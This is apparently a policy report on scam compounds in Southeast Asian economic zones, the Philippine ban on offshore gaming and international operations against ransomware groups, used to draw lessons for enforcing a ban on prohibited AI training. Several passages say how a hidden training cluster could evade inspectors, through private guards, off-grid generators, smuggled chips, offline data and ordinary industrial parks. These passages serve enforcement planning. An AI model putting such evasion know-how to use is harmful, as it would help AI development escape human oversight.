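Some special economic zones attract criminals because the landlord runs the police, whereas scam operators in Cambodia needed a well-connected landlord to keep the police away. A special economic zone is an area with its own tax, customs or administrative rules, often run by a private developer. Governments create these zones to attract foreign investors. Most contain ordinary factories and warehouses, but a few in Laos and Myanmar have become bases for online fraud.

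Casinos arrived in these zones and enclaves before the scammers did. From 2014, the authorities tightened controls in Macau, the Chinese gambling city. The number of licensed junkets, firms that bring in rich gamblers and lend them money, fell from 235 in 2014 to 36 in 2023. Many operators moved to zones and militia territory in Southeast Asia, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Casinos, Money Laundering, Underground Banking, and Transnational Organized Crime* (2024). Officials, tycoons and military go-betweens provided these investors with land, licences and guarantees of security, according to Loughlin (2025). GI-TOC's *Compound crime* (2025) describes how criminal networks refilled the casinos and hotels with scam workers when the pandemic emptied them.

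### What the developer controls

A zone contract can give a company several jobs that a government normally does itself. Each job has a lawful purpose but can also protect a criminal tenant.

| What the developer gets | Lawful purpose | Value to a scam compound | Value to a hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lease of 30 to 99 years | Gives investors time to recover the cost of roads and buildings | Makes it safe to build on a large scale | Small, since a prohibited training run might take only months |
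| Its own guards and gates | Protects tenants' property | Keeps workers in and police out | Large, because inspectors cannot arrive unannounced |
| Its own power and telecoms | Makes up for a poor national grid | Keeps the screens on if a utility cuts the zone off | Large, because no outside utility sees how much power the site uses |
| Light customs checks | Speeds up trade | Lets in equipment and cash | Large, because the chips have to come from abroad |
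| A business whose revenue the authorities share | Gives the public a return on its land | Makes closure expensive for officials | The same, if the tenant pays well |

The customs privilege has already helped companies disguise where goods came from. In June 2019 the United States fined several firms for sending Chinese goods through a zone in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, to avoid American tariffs. *Zoned Out* (Goldberg, Kearns and Peyronnin, 2021), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, uses this case to show how weak oversight attracts illicit trade. Firms in that zone mostly make clothes, bags and leather goods, but a smuggler could reroute AI chips in much the same way.

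A casino is useful to scammers because it handles so much cash that they can pass off stolen money as winnings. An AI developer would have less need for a casino, and would also need far fewer people. Any worker in a scam compound may escape or get a message to an embassy, whereas a small data centre might run with a few dozen well-paid staff who have no wish to leave.

### The Golden Triangle zone in Laos

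Zhao Wei, a Chinese veteran of Macau's casino trade, began running casinos in 2001 in Mongla, a town on the Chinese border held by a Myanmar armed group. In 2005, after a casino there held several Chinese citizens for ransom over gambling debts, China closed the border crossing and cut off the town's electricity. The casinos lost their customers and shut. Crisis Group's *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023) suggests this is probably why Zhao moved to Laos.

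In 2007 the Lao government gave his company, Kings Romans, a 99-year lease on land beside the Mekong, where Laos meets Thailand and Myanmar. The zone covers 10,000 hectares, though 7,000 of those are forested hills and a nature reserve. Kings Romans owns 80 percent of the venture and the government 20 percent, according to Radio Free Asia's *Lao authorities seem powerless to stop crime in Golden Triangle economic zone*. Some of Crisis Group's sources think the state's share has since grown. The investment brochures promised factories, farms and tourism, but the company built a casino first.

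When Crisis Group's researchers visited in March 2023, the zone had become a city with more than twenty hotels. Most signs were in Chinese, and nearly everything had to be paid for in yuan. A private force called the "public security bureau", modelled on the Chinese police, enforced the rules. Lao police reportedly needed the zone's permission to enter. A worker told Radio Free Asia that the provincial police could not help people inside because the police did not control the zone, and a police official confirmed that workers had to take their problems to the zone's own officers.

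The researchers watched customers at the casino's cash desk make million-dollar transactions with bundles of yuan carried in shopping bags. They also saw a guarded compound of four towers with razor wire and barred windows, where locals said captives worked as scammers. But residents and experts told them that most of the zone's scam workers had come willingly and were paid, and that these workers' offices had no bars or other obvious security.

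In January 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Zhao, three other people and three companies, calling them a transnational criminal organization. It accused them of crimes including drug trafficking, human trafficking and money laundering. Zhao has said the zone is a safe place for tourists. The sanctions barred him from the American financial system (CNN, 2020), but the zone kept growing. In October 2020 a Lao deputy prime minister joined Zhao at the groundbreaking of a new river port, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Casino Mogul Zhao Wei Explores Expansion Out of Laos' Golden Triangle*. A subsidiary of Kings Romans had reportedly paid the government $50 million for a majority stake in the port. The company also became a partner in an international airport nearby.

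The currency probably explains part of this. Losing access to dollars threatened Huione, but a business that takes yuan in cash depends much less on American banks. Zhao also had friends in Beijing and Vientiane, the two capitals that mattered most to him. Chinese state media praised him as a self-made success, and Kings Romans said it had invested $2 billion, more than a tenth of Laos's annual GDP.

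Pressure from Beijing had more effect. By early 2023 the zone's managers had closed several scam operations, mainly those that used enslaved workers, after complaints from China and from the Lao government. On 9 August 2024 Laos ordered all illegal businesses to leave the zone by 25 August. Lao and Chinese police reportedly began raids several days before the deadline, detained more than 2,000 people and deported most of them (International IDEA's *Laos* (2024)). Early in 2025 the Lao security ministry declared that no scam gangs remained, according to The Nation's *Spotlight on Zhao Wei after KK Park scam crackdown*.

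Outsiders have little way to check that claim, and the order had given operators more than a week to pack. But the raids showed that the Lao police could enter once their government wanted them to, so the need for the zone's permission was never a real obstacle. The government did not blame Zhao, and at the end of 2024 it gave him another national award (The Diplomat's *Laos Bestows National Development Award on Sanctioned Chinese 'Crime Boss'*, 2024). He then dropped out of public view for several months in 2025 and missed the zone's annual festival, where his deputy spoke instead (Asia News Network's *Laos' Golden Triangle special economic zone tries to clean up its act*). He may have lost favour, or he may have been keeping quiet while Thailand and China cracked down on scams.

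### Shwe Kokko and KK Park

The other big cluster is in Karen State around Myawaddy, across a river from Thailand. The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia led by Saw Chit Thu that now calls itself the Karen National Army, has had its headquarters at Shwe Kokko, north of the town, since 2009. As in Kokang, the Myanmar army lets the militia carry weapons and do business in return for keeping anti-government fighters out. The army doesn't fund such forces, so they have to earn their own money.

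Crisis Group argues that this kind of business needs "predictable insecurity", meaning a ceasefire solid enough to protect expensive buildings, on land the police cannot enter. Myawaddy had both, as well as an airport a few kilometres away in Thailand and informal river crossings where nobody checked passports.

In 2017 the company Yatai began building a city at Shwe Kokko. Its chairman was She Zhijiang, a Chinese-born businessman with Cambodian citizenship. Goldberg and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted him in 2014 over an illegal lottery that took 2.2 billion yuan, while UNODC says he has been wanted on gambling charges since that year. UNODC puts the militia's share in the joint venture at 20 percent, the same as the Lao government's original stake in Zhao's zone.

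Unlike the Golden Triangle, Shwe Kokko was never an official zone, although its developers called it one. In 2018 Myanmar's investment commission approved 59 villas on about 25 acres, at a cost of $22.5 million, but Yatai was advertising a $15 billion city. Yatai reportedly had a 70-year lease that it could extend to 99 years, though Myanmar law allows only 50 even in official zones. In mid-2019 the Karen State government found that the project had gone beyond its permit. Chit Thu announced a pause, but construction reportedly continued. In 2020 the central government opened an investigation, and three army officers were accused of taking bribes over illegal casinos there.

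The coup of February 2021 removed that government. Until then the army had also been pressing the militia, because it feared the militia would grow too rich and too well armed to control. After the coup, the army faced armed resistance across the country and could not risk losing an ally.

KK Park grew up in the same borderland. UNODC lists it with Shwe Kokko and two other self-styled "smart cities" that housed industrial-scale fraud. It links these projects to She and to Wan Kuok Koi, known as Broken Tooth, a senior member of the 14K triad. The Kokang militia also invested heavily in the area. Thai police arrested She in 2022, and he was extradited to China in November 2025. Shwe Kokko stayed open after his arrest because the local militia still held the land and could find other tenants.

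### Cutting off the supplies

The compounds near Myawaddy bought much of their electricity, fuel and internet access from Thailand. In February 2025 the Thai government cut off these supplies to five areas across the border. That same month, a prominent Thai opposition lawmaker argued that the campaign fell short (Ahmad (2025), in *Thailand's Efforts to Dismantle Scam Compounds Near Myanmar Border Fall Short*). Operators switched to diesel generators and to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX.

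The power cuts raised the operators' costs, and Karen militias released about 7,000 workers in the following weeks. But the kidnapping of a Chinese actor in January had led Beijing to put heavy pressure on Thailand and the militias, so the releases weren't due to the power cuts alone.

In October 2025 the Myanmar army raided KK Park and began to demolish it. That month SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. A private company could do this from abroad without the consent of the army or the militia, but scammers had already been using the service for months.

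China's 2005 blockade of Mongla worked much better than Thailand's later cuts to power and internet service. Mongla's casinos needed gamblers to come in through a border crossing, which China could close. Scammers never meet their victims, so they need only power and an internet connection, and they can get both from more than one supplier.

A hidden training site might be even harder to shut down by cutting off its supplies. The developers could bring in their training data on hard drives and manage without the internet for months. On a rough estimate, 100 H100 chips with their cooling would draw 150 kilowatts, which a single generator on a trailer can supply. The generator would need about a thousand litres of diesel a day, little enough to smuggle. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need a hundred times as much, so a neighbour that controlled the fuel supply would have a much better chance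 of stopping it.

During 2026 the junta concentrated on demolishing buildings in Shwe Kokko. It announced on 11 June that it had demolished 56 of the 77 it planned to destroy, and on 6 July it raised the figure to 69. A resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said the crews were demolishing buildings that scammers had stripped and abandoned long before, while avoiding the sites still in use. By 8 November state media claimed that 90 percent of the six-storey scam buildings and 30 percent of the five-storey ones had been destroyed, but gave no totals (DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026)).

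Many of the operators left with their protectors' help. In Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*, residents and officials say Chit Thu's militia hired local vehicles and provided armed escorts for scammers leaving Shwe Kokko. Others have gone to Payathonzu, a border town far to the south held by a different militia, the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army. Residents told DVB that soldiers and men from both militias collected at least 100,000 baht, about $3,000, from each Chinese traveller at three checkpoints on the way. Both militias deny protecting scammers.

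### Who is responsible?

The Lao government gave up control of the Golden Triangle by contract and could take it back, as the 2024 raids showed. It was a complicit host, at least until then, because it owned part of the business and left the policing to its partner. Laos is poor, and its foreign debt stood at 93 percent of national income in 2018. Goldberg and colleagues found that Chinese entities held half of that debt in 2019. Such a government may find it hard to confront a large Chinese investor, but debt to China is a poor excuse for leaving the scam centres open, because Beijing itself wanted them closed.

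Myanmar's central government never controlled the strip near Myawaddy. The elected government that fell in 2021 tried and failed to hold Yatai to its permit, apparently because it lacked the power to do so. The army is harder to excuse because it created the border guard system and places some of its own soldiers in these militias. If the reports from the checkpoints are right, its men also profit from moving the scammers around. Under an AI ban, a foreign government that wanted to close a training site in Karen State would therefore have to deal with both Chit Thu and the generals, and neither has much reason to help.

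Other governments can at least ask to see the lease and press the host to add a right of inspection, or to cancel the lease if the developer refuses. The MIRI draft makes each member responsible for everyone in its jurisdiction, so a member government could not excuse itself by saying it had leased the land to someone else.

### What sets the criminal zones apart

Most zones have more ordinary problems. Goldberg and colleagues studied 110 zones in the five Mekong countries and found reports of environmental damage or conflict with local people at 60 percent of them. Many also bring some growth. The researchers used satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic activity. The typical zone's share of its country's light grew by more than 11 percent in its first three years, compared with 1.3 percent in the three years before.

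In their book *Scam* (2025), Ivan Franceschini, Ling Li and Mark Bo call the scam industry "compound capitalism", a predatory form of business that relies on places exempt from normal law. An extract published by Progressive International draws on the historian Quinn Slobodian, who argues that capitalism works by "punching holes" in national territory. This helps explain why zones attract scammers, but not why scammers fill some zones and not others. The Saysettha zone near Vientiane, for example, also has a long lease and a Chinese developer, but by 2020 it had drawn 79 companies, including makers of electronics and medicines, and the main complaints were about dirty air and waste water.

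Unlike Saysettha, the criminal zones tend to lie on a border, far from the capital, and to depend on gambling. Their developers had made their money from casinos or illegal lotteries before they got the land. Most importantly, the people who guarded the gates either worked for the developer or owned a share of the business. At Saysettha, the developer's partner is the city government, which has its own reasons to monitor the zone.

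Boten, on Laos's border with China, suggests that a zone can change. A Hong Kong company received a thirty-year lease there in 2003 and opened casinos, and by 2011 gamblers were reportedly being held hostage over their debts. China urged Laos to close the zone. A new Chinese operator took over the following year, abandoned gambling and turned to trade and tourism. The hostage-taking seems to have ended with the casinos, but a 2016 survey still found 981 illegal wildlife products in the shops. Boten is only one case, and smugglers would use a busy border crossing with or without a zone. Goldberg and colleagues warn that the evidence on trafficking supports only loose correlations.

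Inspectors looking for a hidden data centre could miss it if they concentrate on the notorious zones. An AI developer doesn't need a casino or a border crossing, and might prefer a respectable industrial park where deliveries of electronics are routine. Outsiders could still watch such a place from a distance. At Saysettha in July 2019, Goldberg and colleagues saw a cluster of mobile phone signals on an empty plot, and three months later a large building stood there. However, someone would have had to enter the site to find out what the building contained.

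## Can a willing state close its own haven, and where do the criminals go?

In July 2024 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines banned Philippine offshore gaming operators, or POGOs, which the state had licensed for eight years. POGOs were online casinos and betting sites that served only customers abroad. Some of their compounds also held trafficked workers who ran scams. The Philippines is a fair test of what a host state can do once it wants to close a haven, because the government could send police into these compounds, and a court later sentenced a mayor to life in prison over one of them.

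### A licensed industry

PAGCOR, the state company that runs and regulates gambling, issued its first rules for POGOs on 26 August 2016. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *What Went Before*, PAGCOR wanted to bring unregulated online gambling under government supervision and to meet its revenue targets. The trade publication Focus Gaming News counts 35 licences in the first year and a peak of 63 in 2019.

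Licensees paid PAGCOR 2 percent of their gross gaming revenue. Manila Bulletin's *PAGCOR a primer on the truth about POGO* (2020) reports that the agency's income from them was 73.7 million pesos in 2016, 6.11 billion in 2018 and 5.73 billion (about $110 million) in 2019. GGRAsia's *Pagcor online revenue leaps due to enforcement* (2019) gives higher figures from the same agency, including 657 million pesos for 2016, probably because its figures include application fees and other charges.

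The licensed casinos relied on 231 service providers for customer support, software, payment handling and office space. PAGCOR's chairman, Alejandro Tengco, traced most of the industry's abuses to these contractors, according to Journalnews' *PAGCOR cleansing continues another IGL license cancelled*. A contractor had a lawful reason to fill a building with foreigners who worked at computers all night and dealt with people in other countries. Scam teams work in much the same way, so neighbours and police could not easily tell them from contractors from the outside. The industry's foreign staff could also get work visas.

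During the pandemic the government taxed POGOs' turnover at 5 percent. Many operators left for Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia, though closed borders and rising costs also contributed. The industry had therefore shown that it could move abroad well before anyone tried to abolish it.

### Bamban and Porac

Early in 2024, officers raided the Baofu compound in Bamban, a town north of Manila. In June, the Presidential Anti-Organized Crime Commission led a criminal complaint against the town's mayor, Alice Guo, and 13 other people (Villanueva, 2025, *Alice Guo found guilty of qualified human trafficking*). Guo, who had posed as a Filipina, fled the country, and Indonesian police arrested her that September (Burke, 2025, *Philippines*).

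On 20 November 2025 a court in Pasig convicted Guo of qualified (aggravated) trafficking and sentenced her to life in prison. The court found that she and three others had organized the trafficking inside the compound (Sinaking, 2025, *Ex-Philippine Mayor Alice Guo gets life sentence for human trafficking*). Seven co-accused also received life sentences, according to GMA Network (2025), and the state took the compound, worth about six billion pesos ($100 million). The original complaint also named a former deputy head of a state agency, who is not among the eight people GMA Network lists as convicted.

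The second raid, in June 2024, was on the Lucky South 99 complex in Porac, also north of Manila, after a captive escaped and alerted the authorities. On the third floor, officers found another captive with bruises on his face and body. A recruiter on a messaging app had promised him a well-paid job, and a van had taken him to Porac, where he had to run scams under threat of injury. His trafficker, a fellow Chinese citizen, received a life sentence more than two years later, according to a Chinese-language newspaper in Manila (菲律宾商报's *Lucky South 99園區人口販運案 中國籍主犯判囚終身罰200萬* (2026)).

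Guo's case meets two of the tests that Cambodia has mostly failed, since prosecutors pursued an official through to a verdict and the owners lost the site. But a small-town mayor with a false identity is a much easier target than a senator, so her conviction is weak evidence of how the government would treat a protector with powerful allies.

### From a speech to a law

Finance secretary Ralph Recto had recommended the ban a month earlier. The Department of Finance's *Recto lauds PBBM's decision to ban POGOs* (2024) estimates that the industry brought the country 166 billion pesos a year in benefits and cost it 266 billion. The costs include investment and tourism supposedly lost because of the industry's reputation, and nobody can measure those losses well.

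Even if the department greatly overstated the costs, the country had little to lose. ABS-CBN's *NEDA chief says benefits of banning POGOs outweigh losses* (2024) quotes the planning secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, as saying that POGOs made up less than half of one percent of the economy in 2022. PAGCOR gave up fees that had totaled 5.2 billion pesos in 2023. The industry had also grown up under Marcos's predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. By contrast, Sims roughly estimates that Cambodia's scam revenue equals 60 percent of GDP. A government that depends on its criminals for money might find the same decision much harder than Marcos did.

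PAGCOR argued against a ban. Tengco had already introduced a stricter licence, and Manila Bulletin's *PAGCOR banning IGLs may result in more problems* reports that the number of operators fell from 298 in 2023 to 46, of which 43 were active by June 2024. The real fall was probably smaller, because 298 equals the sum of the 63 old licensees, 231 service providers and four outsourcing firms, while the 46 may cover only licensees. Tengco also said that PAGCOR had the names and addresses of former operators and was quietly passing them to the authorities. Under a ban, PAGCOR would not have these details for any operator who starts later.

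Marcos announced the ban on 22 July 2024, and President of the Philippines' *Executive Order No. 74* (2024) put it into effect on 5 November. The order stopped all new licences and renewals, including those from special economic zones and free ports, and required every operator to close by 31 December. It did not cover online games run from licensed casinos. It cited Supreme Court rulings that a licence is a privilege rather than a right, which weakened any claim that the state owed operators a renewal. Marcos's officials evidently expected some operators to scatter, because they used the order to ask homeowners' associations to report hubs in housing estates and to direct the tourism department to watch hotels.

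A later president could have revoked the order. *Republic Act No. 12312* (Congress of the Philippines, 2025), which Marcos signed on 23 October 2025, makes the ban much harder to reverse because only Congress can repeal the act. Cabato (2025) reports in *Marcos signs law making Pogo ban permanent* that the government published the act six days later. The act's definition of offshore gaming has no exception for casinos. A first offence carries six to eight years in prison and a fine of at least 15 million pesos, about $250,000. Officials who take part get the maximum sentence, lose their pensions and can never hold public office again.

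### What the ban added to the raids

After a raid empties a building, a landlord with a valid licence can fill it again. The 2025 law revokes the licence, ends the power of PAGCOR and the zones to issue another, and cancels the foreign workers' visas. It also makes landlords liable if they let a hub use their property, which courts can confiscate on probable cause without waiting for a conviction. Gambling hubs are also easier to prosecute, because prosecutors now only have to show that someone ran online gambling for customers abroad. Before the ban, they had to prove trafficking, fraud or some other crime.

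The ban on offshore gaming does not cover a hub that only runs scams, so police still need other laws against it. The ban helps even there, because the operators can no longer use their best excuse, that they are a gaming company. They can pose as a call centre, which is an ordinary business in the Philippines, but a call centre staffed almost entirely by foreigners without work visas would attract attention.

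Under an AI ban, prohibited work could hide behind legal work, since the MIRI draft would let declared data centres continue permitted work. PAGCOR's trouble with service providers suggests that inspectors would have to check a data centre's contractors and customers as carefully as its owner.

The Philippine ban did not remove every hub. In June 2026 the national police chief said officers were now pursuing smaller, low-profile networks in Manila, Palawan and Cebu (Villamente, *PNP vows sustained crackdown on scam hubs*, 2026). Police and soldiers arrested only five people when they raided a hub in Makati, Manila's business district (Radyo Pilipinas, *Lima, arestado sa sinalakay na pogo hub sa Makati City*, 2026).

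But other raids that October found much larger groups. Immigration officers and soldiers caught 76 foreigners at one site in Quezon City, nearly all of them Chinese (Macairan and Punongbayan (2026), in *76 foreigners nabbed in POGO hub raid*). At Subic, north-west of Manila, investigators found 200 Vietnamese working in shifts around the clock and were still trying to determine which of them were trafficking victims (Damicog (2026), in *200 Vietnamese detained in scam hub raid*).

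On 2 October, officers rounded up 259 people at two suspected hubs in Siay and Alicia, towns in the southern province of Zamboanga Sibugay. This is probably the operation that CNA's *Philippines arrests 244 foreign workers in online scam crackdown* (2026) calls the country's largest of the year against illegal online gambling. Ten days later, prosecutors had charged only nine people, according to Damicog's *NBI to Deport 101 Foreigners After Zamboanga Sibugay POGO Hub Raids* (2026). Of the foreigners, 81 had entered under a 14-day visa-free scheme, so cancelling work visas had not kept them out.

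Both hubs had permits. *Sibugay LGU execs to be summoned over POGOs* (Villeza, 2026) reports that the National Bureau of Investigation is summoning officials of the two towns to explain how the operators got the permits during a nationwide ban. The operators may have lied about their business to a careless clerk, or someone may have taken a bribe. Either way, the ban ended national agencies' power to license the industry but left local governments, like the one Guo had led as mayor, free to approve the buildings and businesses that can hide it.

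### Where the operators went

Crackdowns also cause displacement, the movement of criminal activity to another place or form. Le (2026) reports in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* that operators who left Cambodia are regrouping in Vietnam, Timor-Leste, Pakistan, Georgia and Nigeria, among other countries. In late October, two months after Cambodia announced that no scam compounds remained, a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia advertised for a "model" in Pakistan, offering $4,000 to $5,000 a month for shifts from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has gone through nearly 5,000 such advertisements, says syndicates use them to hire attractive women for video calls with romance-scam victims.

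Arrests give firmer evidence of where the criminals go. From the start of 2026 to May, Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners on suspicion of cybercrime. Authorities and researchers there blame Chinese syndicates that are leaving Cambodia and Myanmar, drawn to Sri Lanka by its relaxed visa rules, good telecoms and weak enforcement.

In October, police in Vietnam's Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over a romance-scam operation in a rented hotel. The group had moved in that June with equipment and data from Cambodia. To avoid attention, it hired no Vietnamese staff and did not target Vietnamese people, much as Russian hackers avoid Russian targets. These precautions did not prevent the charges, and nobody in Vietnam seems to have promised the group anything in return for them.

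Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, thinks a 15-person scam operation in Vietnam would now cost less than $4,000 to set up. The organizers can buy second-hand phones and computers, and get scripts, stolen data and money laundering from sellers on Telegram. At that price, confiscating the equipment does them little harm. A scam boss can split his business into operations this small and keep earning, whereas large AI clusters are harder to move and would be of little use if split up.

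Deportation can spread the scam business. "The scams follow you home," Ngeth told Le, meaning operations often move to their workers' own countries. Ugandan survivors say Chinese bosses hired some people who had returned from Southeast Asia in debt and took them to Madagascar. Some workers stranded in Cambodia without money or papers are considering going back to scam work. The Philippines may be a destination as well as a source, since most of the people found in October's raids were foreigners and many had entered as visitors.

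### Has the industry shrunk?

Mina Chiang, who founded the consultancy HRC, considers the industry highly resilient because people take their skills and management methods with them when they move. Her analysts have found more managers posting CVs that list the languages they speak, the markets they have targeted and the size of the teams they have run. She is probably right that the crackdowns have destroyed little of this knowledge, but the increase in managers looking for work may also mean that many employers have closed.

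A compound also gave its owners things a hotel floor cannot, such as guards, captives who worked for little or nothing, and a landlord with connections in the police. Replacing a compound of 3,000 workers would take 200 teams of fifteen. By Hieu's estimate, the equipment would cost less than $800,000, which a syndicate could easily afford. Finding 200 capable team leaders and hiding 200 sites would be much harder.

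The Thanh Hoa case offers a rough check on what small teams earn. Police estimate that the group took 50 billion dong, nearly $2 million. If 88 people worked there for four months, each brought in an average of about $190 a day, a little over half the $350 that Sims assumed for a worker in Cambodia. But police may have traced only part of the money.

More arrests in Sri Lanka could mean more scammers or better policing, and job advertisements show only that someone is hiring. Victims' losses are a better measure, because they reflect scams wherever the scammers are. Researchers would have to count losses in every country the syndicates target, since Chinese fraud cases could have fallen because the syndicates turned to Americans or Indians. Many victims never report their losses, so researchers would also need to trace payments into the scammers' cryptocurrency wallets. If losses and payments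 both fell for a year or two after the compounds closed, the industry would have shrunk, but if they held steady, the crackdowns would only have pushed it into smaller sites.

Even then, the crackdowns would have achieved something if fewer people were held captive. Le reports that people increasingly take the jobs voluntarily, which fits the drop in calls for help to the charity Blue Dragon. The crackdowns have most likely reduced forced labour and broken up many of the largest sites, but their effect on total fraud is still unknown. The Philippines should soon have better figures for its own territory, because the 2025 law requires an oversight committee to report to Congress every year, with the first report due by mid-November 2026.

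## What can be done to criminals whose host state will not cooperate?

The Philippine government could send its own police into a scam hub, but foreign police can't arrest a ransomware leader who stays in Russia. Much of the leader's business is outside Russia, however. The servers may be in Germany, some partners in Ukraine, and most of the paying victims in the United States. Since 2024, other governments have concentrated on those parts of the business.

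### Taking over LockBit

LockBit rented its ransomware to affiliates and ran a leak site, where it published files stolen from victims who refused to pay. Before 2024, it accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the victims that gangs listed on such sites.

In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, working with the FBI and partners from nine other countries, broke into LockBit's network and took it over. The agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* lists what they obtained, including the system that affiliates used to build attacks, the source code and more than 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' data. Police arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine, and authorities froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

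The operation worked without Russian help because the servers were outside Russia. *Updating* (Dissent, 2024) reports Europol's count of 34 servers in eight countries, all in Western Europe, Australia or the United States. Hacking into a server in Russia would have raised the questions about sovereignty that *Responding to Ransomware Within the Boundaries of International Law* (van Benthem and Radu, 2025) discusses. The same method would fail against an AI training cluster if its operators kept it inside the haven and off the internet.

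The investigators also set out to destroy LockBit's reputation. Victims pay only if they expect the gang to keep its word, and affiliates join only if they expect to earn money and stay anonymous. The agency therefore kept the leak site running for a week and published its findings about the gang there. LockBit had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, it had apologized and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built 127 attacks. In May 2024 the agency added that up to 114 of the 194 affiliates it had identified seemed never to have received a ransom, although they had paid thousands to join.

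By then, the average number of LockBit attacks per month in Britain had fallen by 73 percent and only 69 affiliates were still active, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The agency was judging its own operation after less than three months. The fall from 194 affiliates to 69 is also smaller than it looks, because the 194 include everyone who had used the service, and only 148 of them had built an attack.

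LockBit had a new leak site within weeks and padded it with old victims and other gangs' attacks. *Ending the Ransomware Scourge Requires Punishing Its Enablers* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites an industry group that ranked LockBit second in the world for 2024, though the padding may have inflated that ranking. In 2025 somebody hacked LockBit again and leaked its internal records. The incident-response firm Arete found 75 users in the records and more than 4,400 messages with victims, the latest from April that year.

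A new version, LockBit 5.0, appeared in September 2025, nineteen months after the takeover. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counts 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, which placed LockBit fourth among ransomware groups but was only about 8 percent of all victims. The recovery then faded, and CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026) counts 14 victims in July and 18 in August.

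LockBit's targets have changed too. The United States used to account for more than half of its victims, but in early 2026 it accounted for about a fifth, and Italy and Brazil for nearly 9 percent each. LockBit may be avoiding the country that pursued it hardest, or it may have recruited affiliates who work in other regions. If it is avoiding the United States, the pursuit protected Americans partly by shifting attacks to Italy and Brazil.

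### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame targets an earlier stage of the crime. Police in Europe and North America have been dismantling the malware services that help criminals get into a network. The figures for the earlier phases come from Fortune (2024), Riehle's *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (2025) and Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. The figures for the latest phase come from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

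| Phase | Servers taken down | Domains seized or disabled | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 | Four arrests |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Main suspect behind one program arrested in Greece |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | No arrests announced |

The police also released videos aimed at particular suspects, hoping to frighten some into informing on the rest. Recorded Future saw members of criminal forums argue over who the "rat" was and urge one another to leave Telegram. Established gangs advertised less openly for affiliates, and some affiliate programmes asked newcomers for a deposit of about $5,000. Even so, at least 21 new programmes advertised openly between May 2024 and autumn 2025.

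Criminals also distrust one another for reasons unrelated to the police, but this distrust can break up a gang without preventing any attacks. In July 2025 an affiliate called Hastalamuerte complained on a forum that Qilin, one of the largest gangs, had cheated him of $48,000. The forum's administrators took no action against Qilin. He left and founded his own gang, The Gentlemen, which listed 166 victims in the first quarter of 2026 and ranked third in the world.

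Disrupted malware services have come back within months. Lumma, a password-stealing program that Endgame disrupted, carried on through private channels and was being advertised publicly again by 29 August 2025. DanaBot, another target, had resurfaced by that November, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. The police have responded by repeating the operation, which keeps the criminals' rebuilding costs high. The June 2026 phase also recovered 27 million sets of stolen data.

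### Names, rewards and sanctions

Dmitry Khoroshev, LockBit's alleged leader, was so sure of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. In May 2024, the authorities published the American charges against him along with his photograph, and the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned him. The US government offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

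The reward gives his associates a reason to betray him, but information alone won't get him out of Russia. The sanctions may matter more, because an American company that pays LockBit now risks breaking the law. Arete expected this to be a substantial barrier to LockBit's return. That prediction can't be tested by counting the victims named on leak sites, because gangs mostly list those who have not paid.

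Naming a suspect may have worked faster in another case. In January 2026 Interpol published a wanted notice for the man behind Devman, a smaller gang. By early February all three of the gang's leak sites were offline, and its victim count fell from 82 in the last quarter of 2025 to 25 in the first quarter of 2026, with nearly all of those in January. But he may have started again under another name.

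Sanctions on hosting firms have achieved less. In February 2025 the same three governments sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company which had rented servers to LockBit. Zservers probably had few dealings with American banks, so the American sanctions may have hurt it less than Britain's action against its British front company. Its website was still up that autumn. Another host, Stark Industries, probably learned from press reports that sanctions were coming and moved some of its network to a Moscow firm beforehand. Later rounds in 2025 targeted Aeza and Media Land. Aeza evaded sanctions in the same way.

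Exchanges that turn ransoms into cash may be more vulnerable, because criminals have to trust them with money. After the United States sanctioned the exchange Cryptex in September 2024 and Russia arrested people connected to it, some forum members hesitated to use similar services. The Russian arrests probably frightened them more than the sanctions did.

### Arrests abroad and prisoner exchanges

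Police can also wait for a suspect to travel. This works best if the charges stay secret, so prosecutors must choose between naming him, which warns him to stay at home, and keeping quiet in the hope of catching him at an airport.

In June 2025 French police arrested Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport at the United States' request. American authorities accused him of negotiating ransoms for a gang that had attacked about 900 organizations. He denied the accusation, and his lawyer blamed a second-hand computer.

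An arrest can also lead to others. In September 2025 Polish police arrested a Ukrainian who had allegedly worked with AudiA6, a service suspected of laundering more than €336 million for ransomware gangs and other criminals. Data on his devices helped investigators identify more members. In June 2026 police in Georgia arrested two alleged administrators, one Ukrainian and one Russian. They also seized more than 80 vehicles, but the authorities froze or seized less than €800,000 in cryptocurrency, according to FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*. The service would have earned between €10 million and €34 million from laundering €336 million at its advertised commission of 3 to 10 percent.

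Russia has won back some of the people whom other countries caught:

| Date of exchange | Person returned | Case | Time since arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
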